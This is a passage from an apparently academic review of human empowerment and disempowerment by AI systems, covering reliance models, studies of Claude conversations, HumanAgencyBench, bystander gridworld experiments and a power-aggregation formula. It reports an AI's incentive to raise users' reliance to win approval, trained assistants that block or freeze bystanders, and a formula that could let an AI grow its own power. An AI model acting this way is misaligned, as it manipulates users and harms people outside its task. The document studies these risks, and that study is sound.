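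Even the 100% in the third row doesn't prove that the passenger directs where the trip ends. The AI may have suggested a destination that the passenger accepted without thinking. If the passenger goes wherever the AI suggests, even when the suggestions are random, the AI has 2 bits of transfer empowerment over the passenger.

### A procedure

We can combine these measurements in four steps:

1. Fix the outcome before measuring anything, including when to observe it.
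2. Measure each member's influence on the outcome. Changing a member's choice at random and letting the other respond as usual gives their own influence. Doing the same with the other member's choice held fixed gives their conditional influence.
3. Measure transfer in both directions, again by changing each member's choice at random. Only responses that could affect the outcome count.
4. Read the results together.

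In the workshop, an obedient AI places the order after the person has chosen, while a rubber-stamping person confirms the order after the AI has proposed it. In both cases, each member has 1 bit of own influence, because changing either choice changes the order. Only the member who acts last has conditional influence, and in both cases that is the follower. Someone who looked only at conditional influence would pick the wrong member as leader. Transfer distinguishes the two cases correctly because it runs from the leader to the follower.

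| Transfer from human to AI | Transfer from AI to human | Reading, if these responses change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The human directs |
| Low | High | The AI directs |
| High | High | They adjust to each other |
| Low | Low | Neither directs the other |

The condition about the outcome excludes pairs that only trade arbitrary messages. When transfer is low in both directions, the second step shows whether one member controls the outcome alone, both control separate parts of it, or something outside the team determines it. No natural threshold separates high from low, so it is better to report both values in bits.

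A person's influence on an AI is easier to measure than the AI's influence on the person. Testers can run the AI repeatedly from the same starting point with different instructions. But a person remembers the previous attempt, and a few strange proposals may make them more attentive than usual, which would hide a habit of approving proposals without checking them.

The procedure can also miss a veto that the person never uses. If all the test proposals name reasonable suppliers, a person who would refuse a fraudulent one looks the same as a person who would approve anything. Testers could add fraudulent proposals, but some refusals are too rare or too dangerous to provoke.

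The procedure also cannot show where a person's wishes came from. For example, an AI might praise one restaurant for months, and the person might then ask to go there. If the AI drives wherever the person asks that day, and the person ignores its other suggestions, the person appears to direct the trip. To detect the AI's part in the choice, testers would have to vary what it recommended over those months and compare where people then asked to go. A single-day test would also miss any reliance on the AI that builds up with repeated use.

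## How reliance on advice reduces the human's control

The experiments with decision aids measured people's share of each decision over a single session. That share can change over months of use, even if the AI and the task stay the same. Someone who asks an AI for driving directions may check them against a map at first. If the directions are usually right, they stop checking, and a year later they may not be able to find the way alone.

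Oberman (2026) uses this example in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* to question the old idea in AI safety that an AI that can only give advice is safe because people can ignore it. People can ignore any single piece of advice, but they may follow more and more of it over time.

### A model of growing reliance

Reliance, written ε, is the fraction of a person's actions that follow the AI's advice instead of the person's own choice. In Oberman's model it grows with use and fades with disuse:

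ε(next round) = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε).

The growth rate η applies to the actions that don't yet follow advice, and the decay rate δ to those that do. With illustrative rates of η = 0.15 and δ = 0.05, reliance rises from 0 to 0.15, then 0.27, then 0.37, and approaches η/(η + δ) = 0.75.

Suppose the person chooses between two options in each round, and the advice is a coin toss unrelated to their choice. The advice agrees with the person half the time, so the outcome differs from their choice with probability ε/2. Human empowerment is then 1 − h(ε/2) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p.

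| Round | Reliance | Outcome matches the person's own choice | Human empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.15 | 92.5% | 0.62 bits |
| 2 | 0.27 | 86.5% | 0.43 bits |
| 3 | 0.37 | 82% | 0.31 bits |
| Long run | 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.05 bits |

This calculation treats the person's reliance on advice as fixed and counts only their own choice as the input. Someone who could overrule the advice at any time would still have 1 bit of empowerment, even if they always followed it. The lower figures apply to habits of reliance that people can't break at will or don't notice in time.

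Good advice can improve a person's results while reducing their empowerment. Suppose one of the two options is right in each round, the person finds it 70% of the time alone, and the advice is right 95% of the time. The person then ends up with the right option 77% of the time at a reliance of 0.27, and 89% of the time at 0.75. But if each option is right equally often, the advice is as unpredictable as a coin toss to anyone who doesn't know which one is right, so human empowerment still falls to 0.05 bits at a reliance of 0.75. The loss would matter if the person ever wanted the option that the AI considers wrong, because they would get it only in the 25% of rounds in which they don't follow the advice.

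### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman doesn't measure the loss in bits, because a number of bits doesn't tell us what people can still attain by their own standards. He uses empowerment only as a sanity check. His own measure is the value that a person can guarantee whatever the advisor says:

W(ε) = max over the person's plans of [min over the advisor's messages of V].

V is the total value the person gets over time, with each later round discounted by a factor γ. The person first picks the best plan for the actions that don't follow advice, and the calculation then assumes the worst possible advice for that plan. Reliance stays fixed throughout. The person's power is the collection of guaranteed values, one for each possible goal, so unlike individual power, this measure doesn't require anyone to choose which goals to include or how to weigh them.

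In the last example, the worst advice is always wrong, so the person can count only on their own choices, which are right 70% of the time. At a reliance of ε, they can guarantee the right option in 70% · (1 − ε) of rounds, which is 70% without reliance, 51% at a reliance of 0.27 and 18% at 0.75. As reliance increases from 0 to 0.75, the share of rounds in which they actually get the right option rises from 70% to 89%.

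Oberman proves that guaranteed value never rises as reliance grows, whatever the person's goal. The proof assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, which is realistic for a language model. Suppose reliance rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The advisor could use three fifths of its messages as before and the rest to recommend what the person would have done without advice, leaving the person as well off as at 0.3. The worst advisor at 0.5 can therefore do at least as much damage as the worst one at 0.3.

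Human empowerment and guaranteed value can move apart because human empowerment depends on what the AI actually does, while guaranteed value depends on the worst it could do. The table compares three advisors at a reliance of 0.75, for a person who knows which of the two options they want:

| Advisor | Person gets the option they want | Human empowerment | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends what the person would choose anyway | 100% | 1 bit | 25% |
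| Recommends at random | 62.5% | 0.05 bits | 25% |
| Always recommends the other option | 25% | 0.19 bits | 25% |

The first advisor does no harm, but the person depends on it continuing to behave well. Oberman connects this to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. Guaranteed value thus measures how exposed a person is, and it can be low even with an advisor that would never exploit that exposure. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment also credits advisors that actually help.

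Empowerment ranks the last two advisors in the wrong order for this person. It still counts their effect on the outcome as influence when the outcome tends to be the opposite of what they chose, as with the swapped buttons on the drinks machine.

### A cap on influence and a short memory

A person whose reliance on advice is ε loses at most ε/(1 − γ)² in guaranteed value. If each round is worth up to 1 and γ = 0.9, a person can get at most 10 in total, and a reliance of 0.05 can reduce their guaranteed value by at most 5. At a reliance of 0.1, the bound reaches 10, which is the most they could lose anyway. The bound is loose, but it implies that an advisor must gain influence before a person can lose much control.

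A fixed cap on reliance that holds however the interaction goes therefore limits how much control the human loses. A single check before release that people rely little on the AI isn't enough, because their reliance can grow afterwards.

Even with a cap, past damage can persist. In one of Oberman's examples, the world starts in a good state and can fall permanently into a bad one if the person follows the wrong advice. With a cap of 0.05 and bad advice in every round, the chance that the world is still in the good state after 50 rounds is about 8%. With γ = 0.9, the expected loss measured from the start is only 3.1 out of 10, because discounting gives little weight to distant rounds. This figure understates the loss that someone in round 50 is likely to face.

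The AI may also have an incentive to increase reliance up to the cap. In the model, the AI's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on the AI more rate the same answer higher. Increasing reliance lowers approval at first and raises it later, so it increases the AI's overall reward only if the relationship lasts long enough.

Resetting the relationship before the later gains exceed the initial loss removes the AI's incentive to increase reliance. In Oberman's numerical example, increasing reliance lowers the AI's approval by 0.1 units in the first round and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. The discounted gains total 0.097 over a 15-round session, which is less than the loss, and 0.102 over 16 rounds, which makes increasing reliance worthwhile. The threshold depends entirely on the chosen numbers, so it isn't a recommended session length.

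A short memory doesn't limit how much control a person can lose within a session. With a growth rate of 0.15 and no decay, reliance could reach 77% by the tenth round. The result also assumes that each reset returns the person's reliance to 0. But deleting the AI's record of a conversation doesn't change the person's habits, and if some reliance carried over, the AI could still benefit from it in the next session.

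Both limits have drawbacks. A cap restricts good advice along with bad, and a short memory makes the AI less useful for long projects. It's also unclear who would enforce a cap. Oberman points out that the people in any institution that enforced it may rely on AI themselves.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, people either follow the advice or do what they would have done without it, and they never learn from it. But a driver told to "turn left here" might infer that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. People who use advice this way can guarantee at least as much value as the people in the model, so Oberman's upper bounds on the loss still hold for them. It is an open question whether their guaranteed value also falls steadily as reliance grows.

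People's wishes also stay fixed in the model. An advisor that gradually changed what someone wanted could still leave them able to reach their new goals. Oberman defers this case to future work.

The third omission is fading skill. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence on AI with habitual use, delegation and a decline in their own abilities. Suppose the person in the earlier example gets out of practice and, when working alone, finds the right option 60% of the time instead of 70%. With reliance still at 0.27, the share of rounds they can guarantee drops from 51% to 44%. Neither a cap nor a reset would restore the skill.

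The growth of reliance also doesn't depend on how good the advice is. Oberman chose this because a guarantee has to hold for good and bad advice alike, but it means the model can't predict when people would give up on a bad advisor.

It isn't certain that reliance usually grows with use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a study in which people felt more attached to an AI after five weeks of social and emotional use but did not become more dependent on it. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), researchers don't yet agree on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

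### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

The largest study of real use so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens within single conversations. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It treated a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, the study mostly measured the potential for these outcomes.

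One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on such a short scale. Anthropic, which employs two of the four authors, reports these rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
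|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The last row is closest to reliance in Oberman's sense. In that row, "moderate" means that someone regularly leaves some significant decisions to the AI, and "severe" means that they hand over many decisions in several areas of life. Separately, about 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence on the AI for everyday functioning. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most likely to have moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions (about 8%), compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

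These are rates per conversation, so they don't measure how many people are affected. Only 0.018% of conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because people who regret something may never come back to tell the AI.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. It stayed above average when people had apparently come to believe something false, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it was false.

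This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance increases approval but doesn't establish it, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer and provides a reward signal in training. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and the rate of such replies didn't change much.

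Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be a change in the AI, in its users or in who gives feedback. The study didn't track individuals across conversations, so it can't show whether a given person's reliance grew.

Its definition also differs from empowerment because it concerns outcomes instead of capacities. Someone counts as disempowered if they send an AI-drafted letter that misstates their views, even if they could have written it themselves and their human empowerment hasn't changed. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered.

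### How assistants respond and how users feel

An assistant's behaviour may affect how much people rely on it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they expect to support people's ability to shape their own future. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 simulated user messages, and another scored the replies by deducting points for specific faults.

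| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respect an unusual value that the user states | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guide the user without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
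| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to act as, say, a partner or financial advisor | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

Of the behaviors tested, deferring important decisions to the user is the most relevant to reliance. In these tests, the user asks the assistant to make a decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will do what it recommends. The assistant typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Average scores ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a single total would hide how much results vary between behaviors.

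The scores also changed between versions. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. The scoring model's scores matched the average human score moderately well (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), and better than one person's scores matched the average of the others (0.32). People evidently disagree about what supports agency; for example, an experienced user might prefer a reasonable guess to a clarifying question. Each test consists of one message and one reply, so it can't measure effects that build up over time. The paper mentions empowerment as a related idea but doesn't calculate it.

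People's own accounts cover longer periods. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people, nearly all of them daily chatbot users, in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. It combined video diaries with interviews of about two hours in people's homes and offices. Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their lives, for example by helping them communicate at work or understand a child's diagnosis.

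These perceived gains often mattered more to participants than the AI's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that it was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. If this is common, Oberman's assumption that reliance doesn't depend on the quality of advice may be more realistic than it seems.

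Many participants also worried about becoming dependent or losing skills. One was tempted to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum, but told himself to do it in his head. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, caution that people who feel more capable may not be, particularly in the long run. They recruited heavy users of AI, so the results may not apply to people who use it less.

A person could feel more in control while their empowerment falls. For example, good advice might improve their results but leave their own choices with little effect. None of these three studies can detect this, because none measures empowerment in bits. Detecting it would require researchers to vary the advice at random, as in tests of who directs a team, and to repeat the test with the same people over months of use.

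## Dividing an assistant's help among several people

An AI assistant that helps one person can reduce other people's control over their own work, which Yang and colleagues call bystander disempowerment. In their example, an assistant reserves the best meeting rooms for a manager every week. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, although none of them ever used the assistant. The assistant can cause this harm without intending to, because it may treat the bystanders' lost flexibility as just another feature of the office.

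### When helping one person costs another

Yang and colleagues published their study in November 2025 and later revised and retitled it. They count a bystander as disempowered if the bystander has less effective empowerment with the trained assistant than with an assistant that acts at random. To compare the two, they add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight:

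disempowerment = J_B(random assistant) − J_B(trained assistant).

If the total J_B is 12 bits with the random assistant and 9 bits with the trained one, the disempowerment is 3 bits.

Effective empowerment falls when people become more predictable, so a bystander who always takes a shortcut the assistant cleared could count as disempowered even though they get around faster.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees disempowerment. Compared with the random assistant, trade-off actions raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's, each by at least a fixed amount. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it takes these actions so much more often than the random one that the losses exceed anything the bystander gains from its other behaviour. For example, if it takes three more trade-off actions per episode and each lowers the bystander's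 empowerment by at least half a bit, the bystander loses at least 1.5 bits. The bystander is then less empowered overall unless the assistant's other actions restore at least that much.

The theorem explains how harm can build up from actions that all help the user, but it doesn't help much in predicting which assistants will do harm. Anyone who knew how often an assistant takes trade-off actions, and how much those actions harm the bystander, could probably measure the bystander's loss directly. A more practical warning sign is a bottleneck that the assistant controls, such as a corridor it can block. Yang and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as a special case.

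### Blocked corridors and frozen bystanders

In the simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a small grid with walls and boxes. The two humans score points for reaching their own goals, and neither loses points when the other scores, so any conflict comes from the space they share.

In one hand-designed layout, the assistant learned to push a box that then blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also pull boxes, but it never pulled this one back because its reward didn't depend on the bystander. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much.

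The first version of the study tested 110 variations of this layout with different goal positions. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there.

The revised study uses 400 generated layouts, so the result no longer depends on one design. It compares an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal. The table shows how often each of them disempowered the bystander:

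| What the assistant can do | Maximises empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities did not always lead to more harm. An assistant that moves boxes from a distance has no body to block a corridor and has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. But when the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander for a few steps, it did harm in nearly every layout.

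Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap in the last row. The goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that might interfere with the user's progress, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant already expects the bystander to move at random when it estimates the user's empowerment, so it has less reason to freeze anyone. This hypothesis is at most a partial explanation, because in a hand-designed layout from the first version, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment also learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on.

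The random baseline makes it hard to compare rows. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, which lowers the level the trained assistant has to match. This could explain some of the drop to 27%, and a comparison with no assistant might look worse. The gap between 27% and 96% doesn't have this problem, because both assistants in the same row are compared with the same baseline.

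The grids measure only 5 by 5 squares, the empowerment estimates cover only the next three steps, and the scripted humans never learn to avoid the assistant or ask it to move, as people would. The percentages give the share of layouts in which a loss occurred, not how large the loss was. These results are weak evidence of how often assistants would harm bystanders in an office or a hospital, but they show that a bystander can lose out even when the assistant's objective contains nothing hostile.

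### Adding up both people's empowerment

A simple remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues and call the sum joint empowerment. The assistant calculates each person's empowerment separately before adding them, whereas the joint empowerment of a human and an AI treats the two as one agent.

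Yang and colleagues tried the sum in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest. An appendix to the first version swaps the two counts, with an increase in 51 layouts and none in 55, so "about half" is the safest reading. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it averaged only about 2% higher than with a random assistant.

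The summed objective significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's, compared with the assistant that helped only the user. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the sum is a good objective for an assistant meant to help one person. They add that it would be hard to use with many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know which actions each of them can take.

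A sum also doesn't depend on who has the power. If the user gains three bits and the bystander loses one, the sum rises by two, even if that leaves the bystander with none.

### Giving the less powerful more weight

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective that takes the distribution into account. It combines people's individual power, which counts the goals they can attain, instead of their empowerment. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since proved, maximising empowerment can leave every one of a person's goals out of reach. If person h has I_h bits of individual power, the aggregate is

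P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h),

where the sum runs over all people and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula favours the less powerful. Each person contributes a penalty of 2^(−ξ · I_h). With ξ = 1, the penalty halves with every additional bit, from 1 for someone with no power to 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/32 for someone with 5 bits. Raising a person from 0 bits to 1 therefore removes a penalty of 1/2, while raising a person from 5 bits to 6 removes only 1/64.

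Two people with 3 bits each have a total penalty of 1/4 and a score of 2.0. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the penalty is 17/32 and the score is 0.91, although the bits add up to 6 in both cases.

The sum, the aggregate and the definition of bystander disempowerment can disagree about the same change. The table applies all three to bits of individual power, with ξ = 1:

| User and bystander before | After | Sum | Aggregate | Does the bystander lose? |
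|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 4 → 5 | 1.0 → 1.4 | No |
| 2 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 4 → 6 | 1.0 → 0.91 | Yes |
| 0 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 3 → 4 | −0.17 → 1.0 | Yes |

In the second row, an assistant that maximised the sum would take power from the bystander, and one that maximised the aggregate would not. In the third row, both would. The aggregate favours this change because the user started with no power, and the user's first two bits count for much more than the bystander's third. The bystander would count as disempowered, but many people would accept this change.

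In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 to protect people's last choices. If two people have 1 bit each, taking that bit from one of them lowers the score, however much the other gains. Losses are easier to offset when people have many options. Taking one option from someone who has 100 can be offset by giving two more to another person with 100, or five more to a person with 200.

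A person's last bit is less protected in a larger group. If three people have 1 bit each, the AI could take away one person's only choice and still raise the score, provided the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. In general, gains to k others can never make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a thousand others would require a ξ of about 10, and at that value the AI would give little weight to anyone except the least powerful people.

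### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. The aggregate must depend only on people's individual power, treat everyone alike, and rise whenever anyone gains power and nobody loses any. It must also satisfy independence: people whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which situation is better. These requirements, along with one about very powerful people, imply that the AI converts each person's power into a score and adds up the scores.

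Delay invariance, which Heitzig and Potham also require of individual power, then narrows the choice of conversion from bits to score. It means that delaying every goal by the same number of steps must not change the ranking of situations. Such a delay lowers everyone's individual power by the same number of bits, and only three types of conversion then preserve the ranking. The score can be proportional to the bits, grow exponentially with them, or be a penalty that shrinks exponentially as the bits increase. The first gives the plain sum, and the second would favour concentrating power in a few people.

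Heitzig and Potham offer two further axioms, either of which excludes these two and leaves only the shrinking penalty. The first, the Pigou–Dalton principle from the economics of inequality, requires the aggregate to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. The second requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. The logarithm in front of the sum comes from the same additivity requirement as the logarithm in individual power, applied to a group of one.

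Disempowerment focus, the requirement about very powerful people, excludes the plain sum even without the two axioms about inequality. Under this requirement, adding a person with unlimited power must not change the aggregate, but in a plain sum that person would outweigh everyone else. Anyone who wants to keep the sum therefore has to reject disempowerment focus as well as the two axioms.

One reason to reject the formula is that adding a person lowers the score unless that person has unlimited power. Two people with 3 bits each score 2.0, but three such people score 1.4. An AI that could influence how many people there are would therefore have a reason to keep the number low. The score also depends on how the formula treats the dead. If they still count, with 0 bits, a death lowers the score. If they drop out of the calculation, then in a group of two people with 3 bits and 1 bit, the death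 of the person with 1 bit raises the score from 0.68 to 3. Averaging the penalties instead of adding them would remove the bias against additional people, but the score would still rise when the least powerful person died. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, and also disputes about who counts as human, when the AI's decisions affect very large groups.

Delay invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it treats the difference between 1 bit and 3 bits the same as the difference between 11 and 13. The first is the difference between having 2 options and 8, and the second is between having about 2,000 and about 8,000. Someone who thinks that inequality matters less once everybody has plenty would reject this.

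Independence is disputable because power is partly relative. Under this condition, whether it is good to give Ann a little more power and Ben a little less can't depend on Carl's power, even if Carl could dominate one of them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they haven't studied people's ability to affect one another's power.

An assistant that treated everyone alike would owe its user no more than it owes a stranger. If the user already has more power than their neighbours, the assistant they pay for might work mostly for the neighbours.

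The formula also assumes that one person's bits are comparable with another's. Suppose two people are in the same situation, but the AI's list divides one person's goals more finely, with separate entries for tea in a blue cup and tea in a white one. That person will appear more powerful and get less help. Heitzig and Potham recognize that some goals may have more variations than others and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. But this brings back the problem that people care about few of the differences between states.

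They concede that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in how strongly they oppose inequality, but defend them with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham expect an AI that maximises long-term aggregate power to divide resources equally in most cases. If each unit of a resource gives its owner one bit of power, splitting ten units equally between two people scores 4.0, and giving them all to one person scores about 0. The exception is a resource that is useful only in large amounts. For example, a full scholarship might give either of two people 3 bits, while half a scholarship would give neither anything. Splitting it would then score −1.0 and giving it all to one person would score −0.17, so the AI would give one person the whole scholarship.

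The AI would also try to keep power even over time. In an example from the 2025 paper, one person has 2 bits and the other has 1 on the first day, and they swap on the second. The AI should prefer this to both having 1 bit on the first day and 2 bits on the second.

The assistant would be cautious about giving people the means to harm themselves, and more cautious about giving them the means to harm others. It would mostly follow social norms that help people attain their goals, because people plan assuming others will follow those norms. Heitzig and Potham have not formally analysed these predictions.

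Some of the expected behaviour is less welcome. The formula counts only humans' power, so the AI's own power can grow without affecting the score. If the AI did research and shared everything it found, everyone would gain power, but the AI could gain the most because it might be the only one able to understand some of the findings. People could also come to depend on the AI. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan as if it might break down at any time.

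None of this has been tried with several people. The 2025 paper tested the objective on a small grid with a robot and one simulated human behind a locked door, so the robot never had to choose whom to help. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham mention another use of the aggregate that would suit a personal assistant better. The AI would work for its own user, for example by inferring the user's goals, but would take only actions that aren't expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. This would restore the user's priority while limiting what the assistant may do to everyone else. A bystander could still lose power if someone weaker gained enough, and sometimes no available action may satisfy the limit.
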